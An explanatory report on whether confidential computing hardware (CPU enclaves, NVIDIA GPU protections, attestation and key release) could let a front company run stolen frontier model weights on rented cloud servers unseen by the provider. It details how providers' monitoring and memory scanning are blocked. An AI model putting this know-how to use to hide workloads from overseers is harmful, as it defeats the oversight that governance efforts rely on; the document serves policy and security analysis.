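# Confidential computing as a way for cloud renters to hide which AI model they run

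## What does a cloud provider normally know about a customer's AI work?

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features, found in server processors and more recently in AI chips, that keep a server's owner from reading what a customer runs on it. It lets a business put sensitive data on somebody else's machines. AI developers have a particular reason to want it, because a trained model is a set of files that the company hosting them could copy. It would also protect files that the customer had stolen.

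Suppose a state steals the files of a frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems of its day, from the company that trained it. The state may lack advanced chips at home or prefer to keep the work off its own soil. Through a front company, it rents servers from a cloud firm in another country and runs the model on them. The cloud firm (the provider) took no part in the theft and would presumably stop the work if it knew. Whether it could know depends largely on the hardware protection, but also on how much a provider could tell without that protection.

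### The model and the machine

The thief most needs the model's weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes these as the billions of numerical parameters, adjusted during training, that represent what a model knows. Anyone with the weights and suitable software can run the model without asking its developer. A company that keeps its weights to itself, as Anthropic does with Claude, can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can do neither for a copy running somewhere else.

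Inference means running a model after it has been trained. The computer turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies them by the model's weights in layer after layer, and picks the next fragment of a word. It then repeats the process for each further fragment. GPUs, chips first made for graphics, suit this work because they can do many simple multiplications at once. A GPU server, or node, is a computer with several GPUs, an ordinary processor, and its own memory and storage. A cluster is a group of linked nodes.

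A cloud customer commonly rents a virtual machine, a share of a server that looks like a whole computer to the software inside it. The provider's hypervisor creates these shares and keeps them apart. Jones describes it as the underlying software that "orchestrates" the virtual machines (*Google Cloud adds cryptomining protection following widespread exploitation*). Technical writers often call the provider the host and the customer the tenant.

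The hypervisor can also ordinarily read the memory of every virtual machine on the server. It controls the tables that map each memory address used by a virtual machine to a place in the server's physical memory, so it can locate any page of the renter's memory. It can read that page because it runs with higher privileges than anything inside the virtual machine. Encrypting the disk and the network connection does not prevent this, because the processor has to work on decrypted data, which sits in memory while a program runs. Stolen weights would normally pass through that memory on their way to the GPUs.

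### What the provider records

A cloud provider can have the ability to read a renter's memory without necessarily keeping records of it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what data providers collected as of March 2024. It draws on six interviews with commercial providers, held between October 2023 and February 2024, and on the privacy policies of large and small firms, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google Cloud and CoreWeave. It sorts the data into five kinds.

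| Kind of data | Examples | Did providers collect it in 2024? | Could a renter distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses, times of access | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of machines, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster-level | Power consumption, network traffic between nodes | Yes, for monitoring and maintenance | To some extent, probably at a cost in performance |
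| Node-level | How heavily the work loads the GPUs' cores and memory | Some providers did | To some extent, probably at a cost in performance |
| Workload-level | Code, data, training settings | No | The question did not arise |

Customer information is the least useful of these against a state, which can rent through a front company with a real address, a working bank account and staff who connect from wherever they like. Heim and colleagues thought identity checks were feasible for the few customers who rent at frontier scale, but warned that a well-resourced customer determined to hide would require something closer to a bank's "enhanced due diligence", which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a company's ultimate owners.

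Billing data is far more reliable because the provider measures usage itself. A renter cannot make the invoice understate how many GPUs it rented or for how long. Combined with the cluster and node readings, billing data lets a provider estimate how much computation a renter has used and often the type of work, such as training or inference. The provider cannot tell from this data which model ran, because a retailer running a customer-service assistant on a large, freely published model and a ministry running a stolen one could order the same servers and keep them equally busy.

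The provider would need workload-level data to tell the two apart, and it did not collect that data. Heim and colleagues use the term "detailed workload verification" for checks on the particular code or data in a workload, such as which model a customer has deployed. They judged that providers could neither perform such checks nor refuse service to a particular model without directly observing confidential material. A provider can easily close an account, but to block a particular model it needs some way to detect that model.

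In 2024, a provider following normal practice would not have recognised a stolen model on its servers, whether or not the renter had used confidential computing. This information is more than two years old, and what a provider may collect and read depends on its current terms. Node-level monitoring is probably the practice most likely to have spread since then, because the tools for it already existed. Routinely reading customers' code and data would be a much bigger change, because renters pay for servers on the understanding that their contents stay private.

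### From "will not look" to "cannot look"

Heim and colleagues write that providers "cannot typically retain or inspect" workload-level data, and that this is "by design". But this limit depends on controls that the provider sets and can change. A provider may build its service so that its staff have no routine access to a customer's memory, and may promise in its contract not to look. An ordinary virtual machine still has no technical protection that stops the hypervisor beneath it from reading that memory.

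Google Cloud already offers a security service that reads renters' memory. The service, Virtual Machine Threat Detection, scans a virtual machine's memory immediately after the machine is created and again every 30 minutes. The scan runs from the hypervisor without pausing the virtual machine, and the renter has nothing to install. The service compares hashes of memory pages (short codes computed from their contents) and telltale patterns with those of known cryptocurrency-mining programs, and it checks the core of the operating system for tampering. At least once a day, it also searches a temporary copy of the disk for known malware. Peacock's launch announcement, *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection*, presented this kind of memory scanning as a first for a major cloud provider.

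The service does not work on confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the hypervisor can't read it. Google Cloud says the service "can't scan them" because of this encryption.

This exclusion does little to reduce current oversight. The scanner exists to protect the renter, typically from intruders who install mining software on its machines. The renter can turn it off, so a spy would disable it. The documentation describes scanning the virtual machine's memory and disks, but does not mention searching for model weights or scanning the GPUs' own memory. Even on an ordinary virtual machine, the disk scan skips disks encrypted with keys the renter controls. The service does show that a provider can inspect memory at scale without the renter's software taking part, and that confidential computing blocks this method.

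Honest renters have good reasons to want the provider's view of their work blocked, since a promise not to look depends on the firm keeping it. The security researcher HD Moore planted unique web addresses and login keys in nearly two million requests to AI services and tracked which ones were used. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, systems belonging to one Chinese AI laboratory visited the planted addresses after more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October. For requests marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention", the share was about two-thirds. These figures do not apply to renting bare GPUs, because Moore tested ready-made models that a company runs for its customers, where the operator has to process the text to answer it. Even so, a business with secrets might reasonably want more protection than a privacy setting.

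A promise also doesn't stop intruders who come in through the provider. Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that in the later one, criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, used it to reach those machines, and ran their own workload on them. Confidential computing would not stop every attack of this kind, but a host that cannot read its customers' memory is less useful to intruders.

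Confidential computing ordinarily changes little about what a provider knows of its renters' models, because the provider does not normally look. It matters when someone has a reason to look, such as when a court orders a provider to hand over whatever an account is running. With an ordinary virtual machine, the provider could copy the memory and disk, and an expert could search the copy for the stolen weights. With a confidential virtual machine, the copied memory would be unreadable without keys that the provider does not hold. The provider could still supply account, billing and usage records, but these do not show which model was running.

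Heim and colleagues expected providers to sometimes act on information from law-enforcement agencies, not only on what they had verified themselves. A provider able to inspect the customer's workload could confirm or dismiss such a tip before doing anything drastic. Without that ability, it must either cut off a customer who may be innocent or let a possible thief continue, and the agency may be unwilling to reveal the evidence that would settle the matter.

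Automated scanning needs no prior suspicion. A government could in principle ask providers to search every large rental for a known stolen model, much as Google's scanner searches for mining software. The developer would have to give the provider some recognisable feature of the weights to search for. But a scan from the hypervisor would fail if the renter used a confidential virtual machine, however distinctive the feature was.

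### Whether it has happened

As of December 2026, no one is publicly known to have run stolen frontier weights on a rented cloud. In the autumn, Alper reported for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few cases of malicious actors stealing weights had come to light.

The better-documented complaint against Chinese companies is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. In February, Anthropic accused three of them of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Moon's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and the FBI made a similar accusation in September.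 Two months later, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rested on "capabilities extracted from American models". Distillation can reproduce some of a model's abilities, but it doesn't copy the weights, so a provider hosting the result would be hosting a different model.

Criminals also steal access to models. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes intruders who used companies' cloud credentials to run AI models at the victims' expense, with bills of up to $1 million. This kind of theft also leaves the weights in place. In a related practice that is closer to the scenario, intruders break into companies' cloud servers and install their own AI models. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting, attributes this account to John Hultquist, chief analyst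 at Google's threat-intelligence group. Some of these groups have links to states, and one case involved Chinese cyber-spies who had previously attacked the United States. They hijacked the servers instead of renting them, and nothing in the account suggests that they had stolen the models, but state-linked groups have evidently found it worthwhile to run models on other people's machines.

Fireworks AI said that model weights were among the data exposed in a breach, according to Inc. Russia. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, mentions partly built models taken in the earlier breach. Fireworks specialises in open models, so these were more likely customers' adapted versions than a leading laboratory's secret weights. There has been no report of the thieves running them.

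Some former insiders think a state could obtain frontier weights. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that staff had told the company's leaders its controls were lax enough for foreign governments to obtain sensitive technical information with relative ease. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security. After an engineer was arrested in October and charged with hiding a recording device in a conference room, the company said it had no indication he had accessed model weights, according to Nelson in *Nvidia's Spy Scandal Shows How Easily America's AI Secrets Could Slip Out*. "If China wants to get the stuff, China will get the stuff," said Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a critic, who was giving his opinion rather than reporting a theft.

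The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nothing has happened. A state that stole a model would not announce it, the developer might never notice the copying, and a provider following normal practice would not see which model its renter was running. The developers may have unpublished evidence. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI asking for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their model weights. None of the five companies immediately replied to Alper.

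## How does confidential computing keep the provider out?

If the front company uploads the stolen model to its rented server as an encrypted file, the file has to be decrypted before the model can run, because GPUs can only compute on unencrypted weights. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights and the decryption keys inside hardware that the provider's software cannot read.

The server's main processor protects the virtual machine, and the GPU protects what the virtual machine sends to it. NVIDIA's GPUs can do this only alongside an AMD or Intel processor that has its own confidential mode. The table shows the file's path through a server with an H100, a data-centre GPU from Hopper, the first NVIDIA generation to offer this protection.

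| Where the weights are | Who or what can decrypt them | What the provider's software can read |
|---|---|---|
| On the provider's storage | The renter, who holds the file's key | An encrypted file |
| In the virtual machine's memory | The processor, which holds a key for that virtual machine | Encrypted data, zeros or an error |
| On the way to the GPU | The renter's GPU driver and the GPU, which share session keys | Encrypted data |
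| In the GPU's own memory | No key needed, as the weights are unencrypted | Nothing, because the GPU blocks access |
| In the GPU's compute units | No key needed | Nothing |

### The encrypted file

The renter encrypts the weights before uploading them and keeps the key on its own machine. Anything the provider copies from its disks is then ciphertext, which nobody can read without the key.

Commercial AI developers already have a procedure for keeping their models hidden from the provider. In NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, a developer that wants to run its model on someone else's hardware sends an encrypted copy of the model and an encrypted image of the virtual machine that will run it. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the provider first configures the hardware and starts the virtual machine. Software inside the virtual machine then gathers evidence about the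 processor, the GPU and the virtual machine, and a verifier checks this evidence against the conditions for releasing the decryption key. If the evidence passes, a key service sends the key into the virtual machine, and the provider never receives it, even though it runs the server throughout.

NVIDIA wrote this procedure for developers protecting their own models. The checks cover the machine and its software but not who owns the weights, so someone who stole the weights could follow the same steps.

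The file still has to pass through the provider's equipment to reach the virtual machine. Disks and network cards lie outside the protection, and the processor blocks them from the virtual machine's private memory, so they deliver data to a shared area that the hypervisor can read. Software in the virtual machine collects it from there. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, describe the usual precaution of encrypting this traffic in software, with TLS (the protocol behind secure websites) for the network and LUKS (a disk-encryption system) for storage. A provider watching the shared area would see only ciphertext.

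### The processor's part

Once the key arrives, software in the virtual machine decrypts the file. A frontier model is far too large for the memory on the processor itself, so the decrypted weights go into the server's main memory, which a hypervisor can ordinarily read.

In confidential mode, the processor encrypts data from the virtual machine's private memory as it leaves the processor and decrypts it when the virtual machine reads it back. An engine in the memory controller, the circuit that moves data to and from the memory chips, does this with AES, a standard cipher. Software in the virtual machine works as usual. Each confidential virtual machine has its own temporary key, which the hardware keeps inside the chip, hidden even from the renter.

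The hypervisor assigns the virtual machine its physical memory, so it can still locate the weights. But the processor uses the key only for requests from that virtual machine. Depending on the processor, a hypervisor that tries to read that memory gets ciphertext, zeros or an error. Whenever the hypervisor pauses the virtual machine, the processor also hides the machine's registers, which hold the few values it is working on.

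Encryption alone would not stop tampering. A hostile hypervisor could swap two encrypted pages, or put back an old copy of one, and hope that the confused software gave something away. AMD and Intel deal with this differently:

- **AMD SEV-SNP** (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) keeps a table showing which virtual machine owns each page of physical memory. The processor consults the table and blocks the hypervisor from writing to a page that belongs to a confidential virtual machine.
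- **Intel TDX** (Trust Domain Extensions) places a small program signed by Intel between the hypervisor and the virtual machine. The hypervisor has to go through this program to change the virtual machine's private memory layout, and the program rejects changes that would break the isolation.

Earlier versions of AMD's SEV lacked the ownership table. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) recommends SNP to protect against attacks on memory integrity.

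### Starting the GPU in a known state

On an ordinary server, all this work would be wasted once the weights reached the GPU. Gu and colleagues explain that the provider's administrators can normally read and change the GPU's memory and its control registers, which hold its settings and status. They do this through PCIe, the connection between the processor and the GPU.

In a paper on confidential inference, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs list two ways to bring an AI chip into the protected area. The manufacturer can build support into the chip, or a protected environment on the main processor can act as a bridge to a chip that lacks it. NVIDIA has built this support into the GPU.

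A modern GPU contains several small control processors besides the thousands of arithmetic units that do the main work. Three of them matter here:

- The **Foundation Security Processor** (FSP) starts early and checks the software for the next one.
- The **GPU System Processor** (GSP) manages the GPU and agrees the encryption keys with the renter's virtual machine.
- The **Secure Processor** (SEC2) decrypts and verifies incoming data and commands, and wipes memory after use.

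They start in that order, and each runs only firmware that carries NVIDIA's digital signature. Otherwise the provider, which has the GPU in its building, could install firmware that copied the weights out. The GPU driver places the GSP's firmware in unprotected memory, where the host could alter it, and then sends the FSP the firmware's location, hashes and signatures. The FSP copies the initial program and checks its signature before letting it run. That program then loads and checks the larger one that manages the GPU.

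NVIDIA has published only an outline of this design, so Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, had to reconstruct much of it. They added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepted calls made by the closed-source ones and compared the results with the company's patents. Some points remain unclear, such as which component sets up confidential mode and produces the attestation. According to an NVIDIA conference talk, the FSP does both, but according to the patents, SEC2 does. The researchers think this makes no difference to security, since both components are inside the protected part of the GPU.

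### Agreeing on keys in front of the provider

The virtual machine and the GPU must now agree on a shared key over a connection that the provider controls. They use SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard that lets the components of a computer identify one another and set up encryption. NVIDIA's driver runs the protocol in the virtual machine, and the GSP runs it on the GPU.

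According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the driver and the GPU use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method from the 1970s. In its classic form, both sides know a large prime number *p* and a base *g*, which need not be secret. The driver picks a secret number *a* and sends *g^a* mod *p*, the remainder after dividing *g^a* by *p*. The GPU picks a secret number *b* and sends *g^b* mod *p*. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret number, and both get *g^(ab)* mod *p*. An eavesdropper can see the two transmitted numbers but has no practical way to work out *g^(ab)* mod *p* from them when the numbers are this large.

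A provider could try to read the traffic between the driver and the GPU by posing as each to the other and agreeing a separate key with each. To prevent this, the GPU has to prove its identity with a key that is built into the chip and certified by NVIDIA, and the provider's software does not have that key.

The driver and the GPU use the shared secret to derive a set of working keys, rather than to encrypt the weights directly. Gu and colleagues list all 44 of these keys for the H100, and the provider holds none of them. Six protect communication with the GSP, six protect communication with SEC2, and 32 belong to the copy engines, the circuits that move data in and out of the GPU. The H100 has eight logical copy engines, each with four keys: one per direction for ordinary programs and one per direction for the operating system's drivers.

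### Through the staging buffer

The GPU, like a disk or a network card, cannot reach into the virtual machine's private memory. The weights therefore travel through another shared area, known as a staging buffer or bounce buffer. The transfer works like this:

1. The virtual machine's software reads a block of weights from its private memory, and the processor decrypts the block as it arrives.
2. The software encrypts the block with a session key and puts the result in the staging buffer.
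3. One of the GPU's copy engines fetches the encrypted block over PCIe.
4. The copy engine checks that nobody has altered the block, decrypts it and writes it to a protected part of the GPU's memory.

The provider can read the staging buffer and record everything that crosses PCIe, but it gets ciphertext in both places. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the cipher is AES-GCM with a 256-bit key, a widely used combination.

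AES-GCM encrypts each block and attaches a short tag that depends on the key and the contents. If the provider changes the block on the way, the tag no longer matches and the GPU rejects it. Each message also uses a different 96-bit starting value, called an initialization vector. Without that variation, sending the same weights twice would produce the same ciphertext twice. Worse, if *C₁* and *C₂* are two messages encrypted with the same key and starting value, combining them bit by bit cancels out the encryption:

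*C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂*

Here *P₁* and *P₂* are the original data and ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. An attacker who knew one message could then read the other. The driver and the GPU avoid this by counting up with each message. Each keeps its own count, so if the provider replays an old message, the GPU tries to decrypt it with the wrong value and the check fails.

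An encryption key has to be replaced before heavy use makes it less secure. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's software does this automatically, but NVIDIA (2025) says in release notes from the same month that key replacement did not yet work on its newer Blackwell GPUs, or in the mode that joins several Hopper GPUs. For the Hopper mode, it warns that a sophisticated attacker could collect ciphertext and try to break it, and advises customers to restart the virtual machine to get new keys. The lack of key replacement reduces the safety margin for long-running work, but does not give a provider a ready way to read the weights.

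Outside researchers also have not confirmed the security of the most important route. Gu and colleagues examined six routes by which data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU. Programs normally load a model's weights through CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. The researchers listed that route's security as unknown because the software is closed. They found no sign that the weights leak there, but the evidence that the weights stay secret on this route comes mostly from NVIDIA.

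### Inside the GPU

The copy engine writes the weights to what NVIDIA calls the compute protected region, an area of GPU memory isolated from the rest of the server. The weights are stored there unencrypted, and the compute units multiply by them at full speed.

Several rules keep data inside the GPU's protected memory. A firewall in the GPU blocks the host from reading this memory over PCIe. Once a compute unit has used protected memory, any attempt it makes to access unprotected memory causes a fault. The copy engines can move data across the boundary, but anything they take out leaves encrypted. The model's answers return to the virtual machine this way, through the staging buffer.

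The firewall also covers the control registers. A provider that could change the right setting might be able to switch off some of the protection or learn a good deal about what the GPU was doing. Gu and colleagues tested this protection on an H100, acting as a hostile host. Their program read a value every four bytes across the 16-megabyte window in which the host normally sees the registers, about 4.2 million reads. They ran it once with confidential mode off and once with it on.

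| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The host could see roughly 333,000 non-zero fields with confidential computing off and 1,042 with it on. NVIDIA leaves some registers open so that the provider can manage the GPU, but it does not publish what each one does. The researchers asked the company to explain the remaining fields and why the provider needs them. Their scan tested only reading, so it does not show which registers the host could still write to. A zero in the scan could mean either that the firewall was hiding a value or that there was nothing at that address.

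A provider can also reach a server through its baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on most data-centre motherboards that lets technicians restart or repair the machine remotely. On an ordinary server, this controller offers very wide access. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that confidential GPUs close any management path that leads to a customer's data and limit the others to general information about the card's health. The GPUs also disable a hardware debugging port and their performance counters, whose detailed measurements of GPU activity might let an observer infer what was running.

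The provider also cannot take the GPU back and read the data left on it. According to an NVIDIA operations guide (2025), the session keys disappear when the driver shuts down. The GPU will not set up a new session until someone resets it, and the reset wipes its memory. A provider that moved the GPU from the renter's virtual machine to one of its own would have to go through the same reset.

### Is the GPU's memory encrypted?

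People often confuse this protection with encryption of the GPU's memory. Spheron, which sells GPU computing, writes that a confidential GPU needs encryption circuits in its memory system and that NVIDIA introduced them with Hopper. NVIDIA has contributed to the confusion. Its *What Is Confidential Computing?* says the technology works by "encrypting application code, models, and data in use". The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur also refers in passing to keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories".

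The processor encrypts the virtual machine's main memory, but the H100 GPU leaves its own memory unencrypted and relies on access controls. The H100's memory chips sit in the same sealed package as the GPU, so no wiring between them is exposed on the circuit board. Tapping the connection would require opening the package, which Gu and colleagues note carries a high risk of destroying the chip. They consider such attacks outside the scope of the protection.

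The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, by contrast, encrypts the data passing between the GPU and its external memory chips, according to NVIDIA's release notes. NVIDIA probably does this because the chips are mounted separately on the board, where the connections are easier to reach.

It is harder to establish whether the larger Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. In the same release notes, the entry for the B200, Blackwell's counterpart to the H100, describes the same staging buffer as the RTX PRO 6000 entry, often in the same words, but omits the sentence on memory encryption. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, an NVIDIA blog post about the B200 and the later B300, mentions encryption of the links between GPUs but not of their memory. The white paper's detailed account of what Blackwell encrypts does not include memory either. NVIDIA would be unlikely to advertise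 the feature on one product and leave it out when describing the flagship, so the B200 and B300 most likely leave their memory unencrypted, as the H100 does. This is an inference from what the documents omit, and a clear statement from NVIDIA would override it.

Speed tests don't show whether the GPU encrypts its memory. Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that matrix multiplication on a B300 runs at 99.8% of its normal speed in confidential mode. Either unencrypted memory or a fast enough encryption circuit would explain that result.

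The provider's software cannot read the weights in either case, but the answer matters to someone prepared to take the server apart.

### What Blackwell changes

Blackwell adds encryption on the links between GPUs. A large model has to be divided among several GPUs, which constantly exchange partial results over a fast connection called NVLink. In Hopper's multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, the GPUs do not encrypt this traffic. All eight GPUs in the server and the switches that connect them belong to a single virtual machine, so no other customer shares the links, but the protection depends on nobody tapping the hardware.

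Blackwell GPUs have dedicated circuits that encrypt and decrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed, according to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. Software support came later. According to the August 2025 release notes, a confidential virtual machine on a B200 could use only one GPU. After a newer driver came out, a forum user reported a working eight-GPU system with NVLink encryption.

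In principle, Blackwell can also remove the staging buffer. It supports two standards for adding a device to a virtual machine's protected area. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) lets the virtual machine accept a particular GPU as trustworthy and then give it direct access to the virtual machine's private memory. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts the PCIe link in hardware. The virtual machine's software would no longer have to encrypt each block and copy it to a shared area. Circuits at the two ends of the link would hold the keys and encrypt and decrypt the data, and a provider recording the traffic would still get ciphertext.

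This requires support from the processor, the GPU, and any PCIe switch between them. Nertney and Mandakolathur list it as an alternative in one place and describe it as something for "the future" in another, so it is unclear whether it was available in August 2025. That month's release notes mention only staging buffers for the Blackwell GPUs. In July 2026, Phala still found that the path between the virtual machine and the GPU was the main bottleneck on a B300. Removing the staging buffers would mostly improve performance, since the provider already cannot read the weights in them.

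### Who can switch it on

In an ordinary cloud rental, the provider has to switch the protection on. It first enables SEV-SNP or TDX in the server's BIOS settings, which load before the operating system. It then puts the GPU into confidential mode. Nertney (2026), in *Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing*, writes that this takes "a privileged call" from the host, which a customer inside a virtual machine cannot make. The GPU stores the setting and applies it at the next reset.

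Providers with many servers can automate this step. NVIDIA's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode* covers clusters that run Kubernetes, a common system for distributing work across machines. An administrator changes a label on the server, and NVIDIA's software then completes the step.

The customer only has to choose the right product. On one Google Cloud service, this means ordering a particular type of machine with one H100 and Intel TDX, in a zone that supports the feature, according to Google Cloud's *Encrypt GPU workload data in use with Confidential GKE Nodes*. A provider that rents out virtual machines therefore knows which customers have confidential GPUs and could decline to offer such GPUs.

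A renter who takes a whole physical server, usually called bare metal, runs the host's operating system and should be able to make the privileged call without asking the provider. The renter also needs the right BIOS settings, which the provider might not let it change. The renter then controls the hypervisor, and the provider keeps only the management controller and physical access to the building. The provider would have to check a GPU's settings to know whether the renter had switched confidential mode on. Gu and colleagues mention the management controller as one way to reach those settings.

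NVIDIA has begun to support this arrangement as a separate product. Super Protocol (2026), a vendor of confidential computing services, reports that NVIDIA announced "Confidential Bare Metal" in October for existing systems that combine Blackwell GPUs with NVIDIA's Grace processors. The customer has to build and secure the host operating system and all software above it. This is a burden for most businesses, but a state with capable engineers could do it and would depend less on the provider's cooperation.

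The provider can always cut the power or disconnect the network, and NVIDIA does not claim to prevent this. The provider can also turn confidential mode off, but the change takes effect only after a reset, which wipes the weights from the GPU. A renter who checks the hardware before releasing the file's key would then refuse to send the key.

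## What does attestation prove, and to whom?

A renter cannot inspect the server it rents. A dishonest provider could start an ordinary virtual machine, make it look confidential from the inside, and wait for the renter to send the key that decrypts the model's weights. Attestation lets the renter detect this before sending the key. The hardware signs a description of itself and of the software it has started, and the renter checks both the signature and the description.

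NVIDIA runs three online services for attestation. One checks a GPU's evidence for the renter, one supplies the values that the evidence should match, and one shows whether NVIDIA has withdrawn a certificate. The renter can also run this check itself, using an NVIDIA tool inside the confidential virtual machine.

### From the chip to NVIDIA's root

Each confidential GPU has a built-in private key, called its device identity key. According to NVIDIA, no software, firmware or host system ever has access to this key.

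The GPU signs its reports with a different key. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU derives this attestation key at startup from its built-in secret and measurements of its firmware. If it started with different firmware, it would derive another key. The device identity key then signs a certificate for the attestation key, which ties the attestation key to that chip.

A certificate is a signed file that links a public key to its holder. The verifier, the program that checks the evidence, follows a chain of five:

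| Certificate | Whose key signs it | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU's device identity key | The GPU |
| Device identity | NVIDIA's provisioner authority | The GPU |
| Provisioner | NVIDIA's authority for that GPU model | The GPU driver |
| Model | NVIDIA's root authority | The GPU driver |
| Root | NVIDIA's root authority | Its own stored copy |

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier discards it because a compromised driver could supply a false root and a matching false chain.

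The verifier checks each signature up to the root and queries NVIDIA's revocation service to find out whether each certificate is still valid. Each query includes a random number that the signed answer must repeat, so nobody can replay an answer from before NVIDIA revoked a certificate. Passing these checks shows that NVIDIA made the chip, provided that NVIDIA has kept its signing keys safe and used them honestly.

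### The 64 records

A genuine chip could still be running in an unsafe configuration, so the verifier asks the GPU for an attestation report and sends it a fresh random number, or nonce. The GPU puts the nonce in the report and signs the report with the attestation key. The nonce stops the provider from passing off an old report as new.

The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a component or setting. The components NVIDIA lists include the hardware configuration, the firmware, the driver's microcode (low-level code that runs on the GPU), and the states the GPU passed through as it started and ran. Another part of the report identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware.

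The verifier uses those versions to download two reference files from NVIDIA, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. In an example from NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide*, the file name contains only the chip, GH100, and a driver version. Each file has its own signature and certificate chain, which the verifier checks. It then compares the 64 records with the permitted values. If any record doesn't match, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state. If they all match, the renter can mark the GPU as ready for use. The procedure for a single Blackwell GPU is identical to Hopper's, according to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*.

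A mismatch can occur without tampering. On some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA repairs a faulty memory channel by permanently switching it off, which changes the measurements. NVIDIA warns that a sound GPU repaired this way can fail attestation with older drivers, which do not account for the change. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists another known mismatch, in the record at index 9, which Google and NVIDIA were working to fix.

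NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything a successful check can establish about a GPU. It covers the certificates, the driver and firmware versions, the hardware model, the chip's unique identifier, the comparison with the reference values, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. It has no entry for the renter's program, the weights or their owner.

### Adding the processor's report

The weights pass through the virtual machine before they reach the GPU, but the GPU's report does not cover that virtual machine. A provider could attach a genuine GPU to a virtual machine whose memory the provider can read. The CPU therefore signs a separate report on the virtual machine.

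Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, list the contents of Intel's version. Their document, by engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, is a working draft for Microsoft's Azure cloud and has no formal standing as a standard. The most important fields are:

- a 48-byte measurement of what the virtual machine's memory contained at the start
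- four registers that accept further measurements while the virtual machine runs
- a measurement of the Intel program that sits between the hypervisor and the virtual machine
- a flag for debug mode, in which the host can read the virtual machine's private memory
- 64 bytes that software in the virtual machine can fill as it likes, for instance with a nonce or a public key

Software cannot overwrite the four registers, only extend them. If a register holds the value *R* and the software adds a component whose hash is *m*, the new value is

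*R′ = H(R ‖ m)*

where *H* is a hash function and ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end. The only practical way to reach a given final value is to add the same components in the same order. Each stage of the start-up can measure the next one before running it. In NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, this measured chain runs from the bootloader through the operating system's kernel and the drivers to the inference server, the program that will run the model. A change to any of them changes the measurements.

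The verifier also needs evidence that the processor and the GPU are in the same server. Finding its nonce in both reports shows only that both are fresh. The link between them depends largely on the software inside the virtual machine, which collects the GPU's report and is itself identified in the processor's report. Kostal and colleagues include a field in the final result that records whether all the components are provably bound together, as "true", "false" or "unknown". They expect the key's owner to release the key only if every component passes and the binding holds.

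### Releasing the key

Software in the virtual machine sends both reports to the key service. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a separate attestation service that compares the reports with its reference values. This service can also send the processor's report to Intel and the GPU's report to NVIDIA to check. If the reports pass, the key service issues a token, which the virtual machine uses to request the key to the weights.

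These messages cross the provider's network, so the weights' key must be encrypted so that only this virtual machine can decrypt it. In the design of Kostal and colleagues, the evidence includes a temporary public key from the virtual machine. The key service can encrypt the weights' key with that public key, and the matching private key never leaves the protected memory.

NVIDIA and the processor's maker supply the reference values for their own hardware and firmware, but somebody else has to decide which hash is acceptable for the guest image, the package of software that the virtual machine starts from. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* makes the model's owner and the supplier of the confidential platform responsible for the guest image, and requires them to register its hash before the key service releases a real key. The reference design uses Fortanix products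 for the key service, but NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* notes that other key managers could do the same job. A renter could therefore run its own key service rather than use one that belongs to NVIDIA or the cloud provider.

### Which model, and whose?

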